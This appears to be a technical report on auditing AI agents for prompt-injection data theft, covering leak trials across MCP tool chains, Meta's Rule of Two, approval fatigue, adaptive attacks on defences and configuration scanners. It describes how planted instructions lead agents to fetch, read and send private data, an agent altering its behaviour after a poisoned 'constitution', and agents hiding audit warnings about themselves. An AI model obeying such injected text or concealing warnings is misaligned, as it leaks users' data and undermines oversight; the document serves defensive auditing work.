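A complete set of tools makes a leak possible, but the agent still has to follow the planted instructions from one tool to the next. To test whether agents would do so, the researchers picked ten tools for each label, favouring popular servers, and built ten chains. Nine chains randomly combined tools from different servers. The tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server, for reading, listing and sending mail.

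They connected the servers to Cursor and left it on Auto, which lets Cursor choose the model. They planted instructions in a web page or other content and then made a routine request, such as asking the agent to fetch the page. They ran ten trials of each chain and counted a trial as a success only if the private data reached the intended receiver.

Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The figure of nine in ten sounds more alarming partly because one success in ten tries was enough. If a chain works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

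1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A chain that works 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of passing this test, and one that works 20% of the time would have an 89% chance. Three of the chains succeeded in six to eight of their ten trials, while the six others that leaked averaged only two or three successes each.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker, because many agents can read a public web page and the attacker loses little when most of them ignore it.

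The chain that never leaked combined a web crawler, a tool for reading work plans and a tool that published the names of music collections. The researchers believe it failed because the tools were so unrelated that the model had no natural reason to go from one to the next, and they conclude that chains of related tools work better. This is plausible, but it rests largely on one failed chain, and more inventive instructions might have supplied a reason. It is still a good reason not to treat all 37.6 million triples as equally dangerous, since most triples drawn from such varied servers would contain unrelated tools.

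The trials may also have made the attack easier than it usually is. The paper assumes an attacker who does not know which tools the victim has installed, but the researchers installed the tools themselves and wrote instructions to lead the agent to them. A real attacker would have to guess which tools were installed or ask for something general, such as finding a settings file and sending it by any available means.

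A user who reads and approves each tool call could interrupt any of these chains, but many users do not. Zhao and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let an agent run without asking for approval.

### The same tools with different models

The researchers next tested one chain with different models. The agent fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, using popular servers that might well appear together in an office. They tried three versions of the planted instructions: one forceful, one polite and one in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, numbers and symbols. They ran each version five times in up to three applications: Cursor, the coding assistant Cline and the desktop program Cherry Studio.

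Adding up their results for each model gives:

| Model | Trials that leaked data | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9 | 45 |
| Cursor Auto | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25 | 30 |

The model affected how often data leaked far more than the application did. Together, the five models that ran in all three applications leaked data in 16 of 75 trials in Cursor, 15 in Cline and 14 in Cherry Studio. On this evidence, an owner who switches applications but keeps the same model would gain very little.

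Across all models, the forceful instructions succeeded in 29 of 90 trials, the polite ones in 32 and the encoded ones in 18. Encoding usually weakened the attack, but GPT-4.1's only leak came from an encoded instruction, so a test that used only plain text would have missed it.

These results cover models available in 2025, and they do not establish that even GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were immune. With no leaks in 45 independent trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. The trials were also much alike, since they all used the same chain and one of three fixed sets of instructions. An attacker who could revise the wording after each failure might have done better.

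These agents all had the same tools, so an audit of their configuration would have flagged all of them and could not have predicted which ones would leak.

### Why the count of outbound tools may be too low

Only six tools in the census have both the ingestion label and the network label. This is surprisingly few, because a tool that opens any web address can also send data out, as the earlier fetcher example showed. Several ingestion tools in the chain trials have names, such as fetch_url and visit_page, that suggest they open addresses supplied by the model. Bright Data, a server for collecting web pages, has 18 confirmed ingestion tools and no network tools.

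The researchers' definition probably explains much of this. Their examples of network tools send mail or post to the web, so a labelling model would tend to pick out tools described as sending something, but people usually describe a fetcher by what it retrieves.

The test runs could not correct the mistake because they checked only the labels a tool already had. If a fetcher had only the ingestion label, the program asked it to retrieve a page and never tried to send private data in the URL. The 98.0% recall is also weak evidence that few tools were missed, since reviewers using the same definition would overlook the same tools.

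Tools that run commands raise a similar doubt. The census includes 71 servers for command execution, yet only two tools have all three labels. DesktopCommander, which the paper describes as emphasising command execution, has ten confirmed privacy tools and no network tools. Yet a tool that can run any command can usually make a web request unless something restricts it. The researchers demonstrate this with execute-command, so the count of two is better read as a minimum.

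A small correction to the labels could greatly increase the number of flows. If 100 of the 472 tools labelled only for ingestion turned out to accept any address, the number of network tools would rise from 190 to 290. The number of minimal two-tool flows would rise from 5,160 to 45,160, because each of those fetchers could leak data when combined with a single privacy tool. Even if an owner had removed every tool currently labelled as a network tool, data could still leave through these fetchers.

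Some labels may err in the other direction. The paper lists nine network tools and no ingestion tools for a server that connects to Hacker News, a public discussion site. A tool for such a site would normally read strangers' posts, and elsewhere the paper groups this server with others that have many ingestion tools. If the nine labels are wrong, the census counts nine too many network tools and nine too few ingestion tools. That error would offset only a small part of a large undercount of fetchers, but its possibility is a reason to check the labels on one's own tools instead of copying them from a list.

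Data can also escape when no tool appears to send it out. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined 10,655 MCP servers and found a risk of privacy leaks in 1,317, or 12.4%. Some of the risk came from detailed logs, error reports and temporary files that developers had added to see what their servers were doing. The code may contain no request to an outside address, so a reviewer looking for one would miss the risk. A private log on the user's own machine gives an attacker outbound reach only if someone outside can read it or another program passes it on.

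### Larger censuses that ask other questions

Later researchers have examined far more servers, but their counts do not show how often the three conditions occur together. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in tool results, counted 332,130 servers available only over the internet, 151,497 only as packages to run locally, and 21,129 both ways. Its researchers contacted 332,130 internet endpoints on 12 November 2026, and 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. Its figures imply about 1.2 million tools, nearly a hundred times as many as Zhao and colleagues examined.

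The advertising study also called 355,460 tools, so running tools on this scale is now practical. Its researchers chose tools that only read data, accept made-up inputs and don't handle private information. These precautions are reasonable when calling strangers' tools, but they exclude the tools that an auditor of sensitive access most needs to test.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026, looking for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. One such weakness, similar to the fetcher problem, is code that requests an outside address without checking it. The scanner flagged it in 191 servers, or 1.33%, and correcting for false alarms lowered the rate to 0.95%. This rate does not measure how many tools are outbound, because a tool that checks its addresses may still be able to send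 email.

Kraishan also checked samples of the scanner's findings by hand. Overall precision was 56%, with 71% for unchecked requests but only 24% for excessive authority. A simple scanner can recognise a web request from a line of code, but judging whether a server has too much authority requires knowing how the server uses it. He warns that published rates for MCP weaknesses may differ because the detectors differ, even if the servers are equally safe.

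Studies are also hard to compare because they count different units. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from four directories and detected 833 vulnerable servers. Its rate of 4.44% for the directory mcp.so appears to divide 377 vulnerable servers by 8,484 tools. That rate can't be compared directly with the 27.2% of servers or the 8.7% of tools in the earlier census, and it also measures something different.

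The results also depend on where researchers look for servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) argues that curated collections and code repositories give biased estimates of what is exposed on the internet. Its researchers searched eleven kinds of sources and confirmed 640 working servers. The criticism applies to Zhao and colleagues' census, which was drawn from directories. But internet-facing servers are also an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out many of the file readers that people run on their own machines.

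The tools may have changed since 2025. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 public tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. Outsiders cannot see all of these changes, so the rise does not measure outbound reach, but it gives some reason to expect more of it than in 2025.

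Individual servers change too. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their advertised description, packages or internet addresses. The registry does not store servers' tool definitions, so an auditor cannot use it to check whether a tool labelled in 2025 still does the same thing.

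## Meta's Rule of Two as an audit standard

A scanner can report that an agent's tools meet all three conditions, but the owner still needs to know what would count as a fix. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared on 31 October 2025, sets a limit that developers can design to and auditors can test against. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
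- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context window, which is the text the model works from. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without supervision, through either human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta proposes the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

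For an auditor, a session s fails when

A(s) ∧ B(s) ∧ C(s) ∧ ¬V(s)

where V(s) means that a person or program reliably validates what the agent does. (Meta's letters differ from those in the earlier flagging rule. Here A stands for untrusted input and B for sensitive access.)

### What changes for the auditor

Property [C] is wider than outbound reach because it includes changing state, a term Meta does not define. An auditor could borrow the definition in *ROPE* (2026), a paper on defending agents against injected text. The paper classes a tool as state-changing if using it transmits data or has any effect beyond the agent's own context, and as read-only otherwise. Payments, outgoing messages, file edits, deletions and new access rights all count as state changes.

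An OpenAI test shows why the wider property matters. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injections, to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the attack cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. None of these actions involved stealing data, so cutting outbound reach would not have prevented them.

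Property [B] covers systems as well as data. An agent that reads public bug reports and can restart a company's production servers fails Meta's rule even if it can't read private records or send messages, although it would pass an audit for data theft.

The wider definitions also flag more agents. Under *ROPE*'s definition, almost every coding agent has [C] because it edits files, so its owner can only choose between blocking untrusted input and removing access to anything sensitive.

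An auditor applies the rule to each session, so a list of tools is not enough. The auditor also has to find out which tools can be active in the same session and what starts a new one. Two agents with identical tools can get different results if only one of them does web research and mailbox work in separate sessions.

### Removing each property from Email-Bot

Meta explains the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, reads the existing inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with an instruction to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can work. Meta offers a repair for each:

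| Property removed | Meta's repair | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| [A] | Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Whether the filter acts before the model reads a message, and whether friends forward strangers' text |
| [B] | Email-Bot has no sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment | Whether any real mail or working credentials remain |
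| [C] | Email-Bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | What a message to a trusted recipient could do, and whether the person really reads drafts |

Removing [A] is difficult because the same inbox supplies both the hostile text and the private data. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's notes on Meta's post, calls this the big problem and asks how to tell spam from private mail. A list of trusted senders avoids judging content, but an attacker may take over a friend's account. The list also prevents Email-Bot from summarising mail from new correspondents, which is part of its job.

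Without [B], an email assistant can't access the user's real email. Removing [B] works better for another of Meta's examples, a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. The user may still type something private into the initial request, so an auditor should ask what people normally tell the agent.

Removing [C] lets Email-Bot keep its access to the inbox and read mail from anyone, but it can still send messages. Meta names phishing emails to the user's friends as one possible attack, and a list of trusted recipients would probably include those friends. Even mail to the user's own address can leak data. In May 2026 Willison described such a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker.

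Meta's hypothetical travel assistant has a narrower restriction. It may open web addresses that trusted sources return but not ones it has constructed itself. mbgsec welcomes this approach because it limits what a tool accepts without removing the tool. The auditor then has to examine the restriction itself, since the tool will still be on the agent's tool list.

For a coding agent with access to production systems, Meta suggests filtering all of the agent's inputs by author. mbgsec doubts this is practical, because most code changes carry no signature that proves who wrote them.

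### What stays in a session and what passes to the next

An agent can also switch configurations partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts in [AC] while it browses the internet, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate.

The order matters because hostile text stays in the context window after the agent stops browsing, and private data stays there after the agent loses access to the files. Once an agent has read both, the owner can make the session safe only by removing [C]. An auditor should therefore count [A] as present for the rest of the session once the agent has read untrusted text, and [B] once it has read private data. The auditor should also check that the switch blocks changes to state, since Meta's example mentions only communication. Finally, the auditor should check that program code enforces the switch, because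 an instruction to the model would not be enough.

Starting a new session clears the context window but not the agent's saved files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether someone other than an agent's owner could keep influencing it through an editable outside document. The agent, Ash, treated the document as its constitution, and the outsider added "holidays" with special rules. Ash then tried to shut down other agents, removed users from a chat server, sent unauthorised emails and shared the altered constitution with other agents. An SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session, and recommends logging each write to memory as a security event.

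Notes can carry hostile text between two sessions of one agent, just as they can between the two agents in the earlier shared-folder example. Suppose that in the morning an agent has no access to private data, browses the web and saves a note. In the afternoon it reads the note, reads its owner's mailbox and sends replies. The morning session is [AC] and the afternoon one appears to be [BC], so both pass the Rule of Two.

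mbgsec asks whether [C] includes changes to the agent's own stored state. Counting the note as a state change would not solve this case, because the morning session already has [C] and still passes. The auditor has to carry [A] forward, so that a session has it whenever it reads something that an earlier session with [A] wrote. Property [B] needs the same treatment because a note may contain private data.

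A drawback of this stricter count is that if all sessions share one memory, the labels spread until nearly every session has both [A] and [B]. Owners can slow this down by keeping separate memories for separate jobs, or by having someone review a note before the agent uses it again.

### Objections to the rule

Willison (2025) at first welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that his own three conditions cover only data theft and that adding "changing state" neatly solved this. He then had second thoughts about Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with [A] and [C] can do damage without access to private data, and that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

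One of the rule's authors replied that [B] covers any sensitive system. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. This answers most of the objection, but the auditor must still decide which systems are sensitive. For example, if an agent can post from a company's public account, the auditor should probably treat that account as a sensitive system.

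The authors also accepted that "safe" was wrong and changed the label to "lower risk". They now describe the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection. Meta's post lists remaining dangers for agents that pass, including spam, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes. An [AB] agent can also give its user false information that an attacker planted, and the user may act on it. A pass therefore doesn't establish that an agent is secure.

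The Sophos author in SC Media argues that people want an agent to read their data, understand outside information and act on it, which takes all three properties. The author adds that companies' pilot projects fail when they restrict agents too heavily. Meta allows such agents to run under supervision, but concedes that some popular uses will fit the rule poorly, such as a background process where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. For those agents, the audit result depends on whether the auditor accepts some other form of validation.

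### When human approval should count

An auditor who exempts every agent with an approval button will pass many agents that nobody is really supervising. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

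Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful in real work. Even so, the drop after 50 prompts suggests that an auditor should ask how many approvals a person handles in a session.

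Settings can also remove the approval step without changing the agent's tools. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The auditor needs to see the settings people actually use.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a paper on controlling agents through the operating system, gives usable criteria for approvals. A person should be able to understand the request, and an auditor should be able to check it later. Approval should cover a narrow action for a limited time and supplement fixed rules, not replace them. A request to send a specific draft to a specific address could meet these criteria, but a request for permanent permission to run any shell command could not.

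People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want different work done, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they notice attacks. An auditor could repeat Anthropic's experiment, with a harmless prompt that only looks dangerous, to test whether the people whose approval is supposed to justify the exemption would notice an attack.

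### The case for not relying on defences

The Rule of Two would be unnecessary if models could reliably refuse injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed set of known attacks.

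Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In the automated attacks, a program generates hostile text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it, let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. PIGuard, a separate filter that detects injections, had the lowest adaptive attack success rate, at 71%. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants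 together succeeded in all of them.

The researchers put no tight limit on the computing power for their attacks, and they could see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked. A stranger who plants text on a web page may get no feedback. Some of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaking, which is a different problem. The results show that a defence's success against a list of old attacks is poor evidence of safety, but they do not mean that 90% of attacks on a well-defended agent will work. Willison took the paper as a strong case for Meta's rule.

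### How well the 2026 models resist injection

Newer models have far better results. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. By July 2026, Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The improvement is large, though the two tests may not have been identical.

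Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each with auto mode on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Without auto mode's protection, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he worries about the 11% of dangerous commands it would have allowed.

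Other tests of the same models give different results:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, with the product's automatic review | 0% | 5.83% |
| Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | not reported |
| PromptArmor's benchmark of office tasks | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | not reported | 0.05% |

Reported attack success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 0.05% to 33.3%. OpenAI measured the lowest using its own attacking model, whose attacks it also uses in training, so GPT-5.6 Sol had already been trained against that kind of attacker. The highest comes from a vendor that sells protection against such attacks. PromptArmor's newest results also cover later models, with rates of 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2.

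Attack success also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had a 78.6% chance of getting through by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. An owner therefore can't use the coding figure to show that an agent that clicks through websites resists attacks.

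The result of zero in 720 is also weaker than it looks. With no successful attack in 72 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios open to attack could still be as high as about 4% at the 95% confidence level. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they were not adaptive attacks on the models in the test. Adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of Anthropic's documentation. That rate is low, but an attacker can try many times. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays a researcher's claim that an attack on auto mode works 80% of the time, though it does not rely on classic prompt injection.

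Nasr and colleagues' work therefore does not show that current models are easy to hijack, but an owner cannot use the 2026 figures to justify ignoring the possibility. An auditor can reasonably use good test results to decide which flagged agents need attention first, but should still count [A] because hostile text still reaches the model.

It is harder to decide whether auto mode counts as "another reliable means of validation." Given Anthropic's figures, accepting a tired user's approval but rejecting auto mode would be inconsistent. But Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. In a pilot with the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. An auditor might accept auto mode where mistakes are easy to undo, and require a stricter control where one mistake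 could expose a customer database.

### The SANS and AWS guidance

In September 2026, authors from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) published guidance for companies that run or are building agents. The guidance uses Willison's three conditions and advises companies not to let any one component meet all three, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

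Whether an agent passes this test depends on what counts as a component. If a component is a whole agent, the test is at least as strict as counting the properties present in one session. If a component is a single tool, the web fetcher, file reader and mail sender from the earlier example could each pass even though one agent uses them all. An auditor should also apply Meta's test to the session, and trace what passes between agents when a company splits the permissions among them.

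The guidance relies less on the model than Anthropic does. It states that "the model is never the control" and presents default-deny as the most important design pattern. Under default-deny, a policy engine outside the model checks each tool call and refuses any that the company's rules do not permit. This check still works after an injection has succeeded. It can also enforce a restriction such as Email-Bot's list of recipients, although someone has to write the list correctly.

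The paper also recommends that the system apply the user's own permissions when it retrieves data, before anything reaches the model. An agent shouldn't be able to open a record that its user can't open in the normal application. This narrows [B] but does not remove it, since most users have access to some data worth stealing.

Meta's rule requires human supervision when an agent has all three properties. The SANS and AWS guidance instead requires human approval for every high-impact action, however confident the system is, and lets low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. An agent with only [B] and [C] could delete a production database without supervision under Meta's rule, but the SANS and AWS guidance would require approval first.

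## Scanners that read an agent's settings files

An agent's settings files record many of the limits that determine whether it meets the three conditions, such as who may send it messages and which websites it may open. A scanner can read these files without starting a server, which avoids the risk Snyk Agent Scan takes when it launches local servers to list their tools. But the files show what the owner configured, which may differ from what the agent can do.

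### OpenClaw's built-in audit

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. By late April 2026, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 GitHub stars. A background program called the gateway connects the messaging apps to a language model that can run shell commands and open files. An ordinary installation can easily meet all three conditions, because the agent can read its user's files, open strangers' web pages and send messages.

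OpenClaw comes with a command, `openclaw security audit`, that checks the owner's set-up. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* describes three ways to run it:

- Plain mode reads the configuration and checks the permissions on OpenClaw's files. It changes nothing.
- Deep mode also contacts the running gateway, runs any security checks that plugins supply, and scans the code of plugins and skills for suspicious patterns.
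- Fix mode makes a fixed set of repairs and then reports what remains.

Plain mode doesn't scan the code in skills, so it can't distinguish malicious skills from legitimate ones. This is a serious gap for anyone who installs skills from OpenClaw's public marketplace. According to Li and colleagues, the security firm Koi Security initially found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (about 12%), and later reports raised the total to 1,184.

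Deep mode reads at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips any file larger than 1 MiB, according to OpenClaw's catalogue of findings, *Security audit checks*. When the scan reaches its limit, the audit warns that some files went unread. The warning doesn't indicate whether those files are dangerous, so someone has to review them by hand.

Fix mode closes most chat groups that were open to anyone, so only approved senders can reach the agent. It also tightens the permissions on configuration, credential and session files, so other accounts on the computer can't read or change them. It does not disable tools, replace passwords or keys, remove plugins or skills, or change the gateway's network exposure.

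After a successful fix, an agent that could read private files and browse the web can still do both. The fix removes one source of untrusted input, strangers in chat groups, but not web pages. Leaving the agent's tools in place is sensible, since removing one automatically could break the owner's work, but the owner still has to make the changes that matter most for preventing data theft. If another account has already copied a key, tightening the file's permissions won't protect it, and the owner has to replace the key by hand.

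### OpenClaw's checks, sorted by condition

The catalogue lists more than 100 checks. These examples show how they relate to the three conditions:

| What the audit examines | Example of a finding | Severity | Related condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential files | Other accounts can read stored API keys | warning | sensitive access, but by other people |
| Who may message the agent | Anyone can send it direct messages | critical | untrusted input |
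| Web and browser tools | A small model has them without a sandbox | critical | untrusted input and outbound reach |
| Sandboxing | The sandbox shares the computer's own network | critical | outbound reach |

The credential checks test whether other users can read the stored keys, rather than whether the agent has sensitive access. In its threat model of OpenClaw, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a critical rating to a data directory that other users can read, and recommends limiting access to the owner's account. An agent outside a sandbox normally runs under that account, so it can still read every file in the directory. Even when these checks pass, an injected instruction might still get the agent to reveal the keys.

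The messaging checks come closer to testing for the condition they relate to, which is untrusted input. The audit flags open direct messages, lists of approved senders that rely on names people can change, and sessions shared by several senders. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway and recommends separate gateways and credentials for people who do not trust each other. A warning that many people can message the agent therefore means the owner is using OpenClaw in a way its security model does not cover.

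Several sandbox checks catch settings that have no effect. The audit reports when an owner has written rules for a sandbox but never switched it on. It also warns when the owner has disabled the file-editing tools but left shell commands available without a sandbox, because a shell command can edit files too. The attack on Antigravity relied on the same weakness.

The catalogue covers outbound reach the least. It has no separate check for whether the agent can send data to arbitrary web addresses, though OpenClaw says the list is not exhaustive. The catalogue mentions web tools mainly in a warning about small models.

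### Checks that join conditions

OpenClaw has one of the few warnings that combine several settings. It appears when a model with 300 billion parameters or fewer has web or browser tools and no sandbox. The web tools supply untrusted input and outbound reach, and without a sandbox the agent can probably reach private files. Model size is included because small models tend to be easier to hijack.

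An earlier version of the audit's code was stricter than this description. It cleared a small model only if every session ran in a sandbox and all the web tools were off. It also took the model's size from its name, such as "mistral-8b", so it skipped any small model whose name didn't include a size.

A model's size is only a rough guide to its resistance. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, well above the limit, but it leaked data in most of Zhao and colleagues' trials.

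Another group of checks looks for settings that let strangers reach powerful tools. The most relevant one reports open groups or direct messages that give access to command or file tools without a sandbox or similar restriction. This comes close to testing for all three conditions, because the strangers' messages are untrusted input, the tools can give sensitive access, and the agent's replies may carry private data back to the strangers.

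These joined checks would miss an agent that can browse the web and open private files if it uses a large model and only its owner can message it, even though that agent meets all three conditions. The audit might report individual settings, such as unrestricted shell access, without connecting them to data theft.

The owner can also hide findings by listing them as accepted. The audit then adds a notice that its output is filtered, and nobody can turn this notice off. The list is part of the settings, and when the agent tries to change it, OpenClaw applies only its ordinary approval rules for shell commands. An agent with broad shell access could thus hide warnings about itself, so an auditor should read the accepted findings as well as the active ones.

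### xrails and its attack paths

xrails is an open-source linter, a program that checks files against fixed rules. It covers Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, OpenClaw, MCP servers and skills. According to its project description, *xrails*, the program reads each settings file and turns the contents into facts in a common format, such as "network access is on" or "approvals are off". It then applies 40 rules to the resulting graph of facts. No language model decides whether a rule applies, so the same files always give the same findings.

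Eight of the rules look for attack paths, which combine facts that may come from different files. The main one reports a path for stealing secrets when

K ∧ R ∧ N ∧ B

K means the project contains a file that seems to hold secrets, R means the agent can read the project's files, N means the agent has network access, and B means the owner has switched off approval prompts.

The formula covers sensitive access (K and R together) and outbound reach (N), but not untrusted input. This makes little difference in the project's own example, because the agent has a tool that fetches any web page, and those pages are untrusted input. But the rule could also flag an agent that never reads an outsider's text and uses its network access only to send reports to its owner.

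B is an extra requirement that resembles the exemption for human approval in Meta's Rule of Two. It has the same weakness, because the scanner doesn't report this finding for an agent with approval prompts, even if the user approves everything without looking.

The formula also depends on finding a secrets file. A connector like the Supabase server can give an agent access to a whole database without putting a key in the project. Such a project may have no K, so the rule would miss the agent's sensitive access. xrails can also raise false alarms. To protect users, it records only whether a secret has a value and discards the value, so it may treat a made-up key as real. It gives less weight to findings in folders with names such as "examples" and "docs", where made-up keys are common.

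Its overall grade is hard to interpret. In one sample report, a repository with two critical findings, four high and one medium scores 28 out of 100. In another, a set-up with the same number of high and medium findings but no critical ones scores only 10. The samples may come from different versions, but an auditor should look at the findings before comparing grades.

Another linter, CoChat's *Carapace For OpenClaw*, checks OpenClaw gateways against 24 rules. Codacy, which sells code analysis, offers AgentLinter, which looks for 16 patterns of exposed secrets and for contradictions between configuration files. If one file forbids something that another allows, an auditor who reads only the first would think the agent was restricted.

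### mcp-audit with and without a connection

At least two programs are called mcp-audit. The one with a settings-only mode is by the developer saagpatel, and its documentation appears in Socket's *mcp-audits*. This program finds the MCP servers set up for Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf.

By default, the program connects to each server, starting the local ones, and reads the descriptions of their tools. With `--skip-connect`, it reads only the settings and infers risks from clues such as the command that starts a server, the server's address and the names of any credentials. For example, if a settings file gives a server called "notes" a credential named MAIL_TOKEN, the program can infer that the server has access to someone's mail, but it can't tell whether the tools read mail, send it or do both.

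The project includes invented configurations that show what settings-only mode can and cannot prove. Its documentation lists the lethal trifecta check among those that the connected scan adds. This check looks for a tool that reads files, one that takes in untrusted content and one that can send data out. It gives a high rating when a single server covers all three, and a medium rating when the combination needs several servers.

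The lower rating seems wrong when one agent uses all the servers, since it can pass data from one to another. The rating makes more sense for a scan of a whole machine, where one server may be configured for Claude Desktop and another for Cursor, so neither application has the full set.

The program also gives each server a risk score from 0 to 10, calculated as a weighted sum of its capabilities, and classes 7 or more as high risk. In the sample output, a file server scores 6.8 and a web fetcher 3.5, so neither is high risk. But an agent connected to both has the pair that leaks data in the worked example at the start.

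The trifecta check may not catch this pair either. The sample output labels the fetcher as having network access but not as able to send data out, much as Zhao and colleagues' census did with many fetchers. A separate check for outgoing data gives a high rating to any tool that lets the caller choose any destination. A user should therefore run both checks and compare the results.

When another agent calls mcp-audit as a tool, the response lists any requested check that the program skipped or could not complete, which keeps an unfinished check from looking like a pass. The list doesn't include checks that nobody requested.

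### One repository and several reports

Suppose a small web shop keeps its code in a repository and uses Claude Code to work on it. Three files matter:

- `.claude/settings.json` lets the agent run `cat`, a shell command that prints a file, without asking.
- `.env` contains the key to the shop's payment service, and no rule stops the agent from reading it.
- `.claude/settings.local.json` lets the agent fetch any web page without asking.

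The agent meets all three conditions because it can print the key, read a stranger's page and put the key into a web address. Each file looks fairly harmless on its own, and the last may exist only on one developer's computer, so colleagues who review the shared code would never see it.

Since the repository is invented, these are the results to expect from the documentation:

| Audit | Approval prompts on | Approval prompts off |
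|---|---|---|
| Rule for the three conditions | flags the agent | flags the agent |
| xrails | reports unrestricted web fetching and the unprotected secrets file separately | also reports the missing prompts and the full path for stealing secrets |
| mcp-audit | finds no servers | finds no servers |
| OpenClaw's audit | does not cover Claude Code | does not cover Claude Code |

xrails does well once the owner has switched the prompts off. With prompts on, it would probably miss the path even though no prompt would interrupt the attack, because the owner has already permitted both `cat` and web fetching. An auditor who sees the two separate findings should ask whether the agent can carry out the whole sequence without approval.

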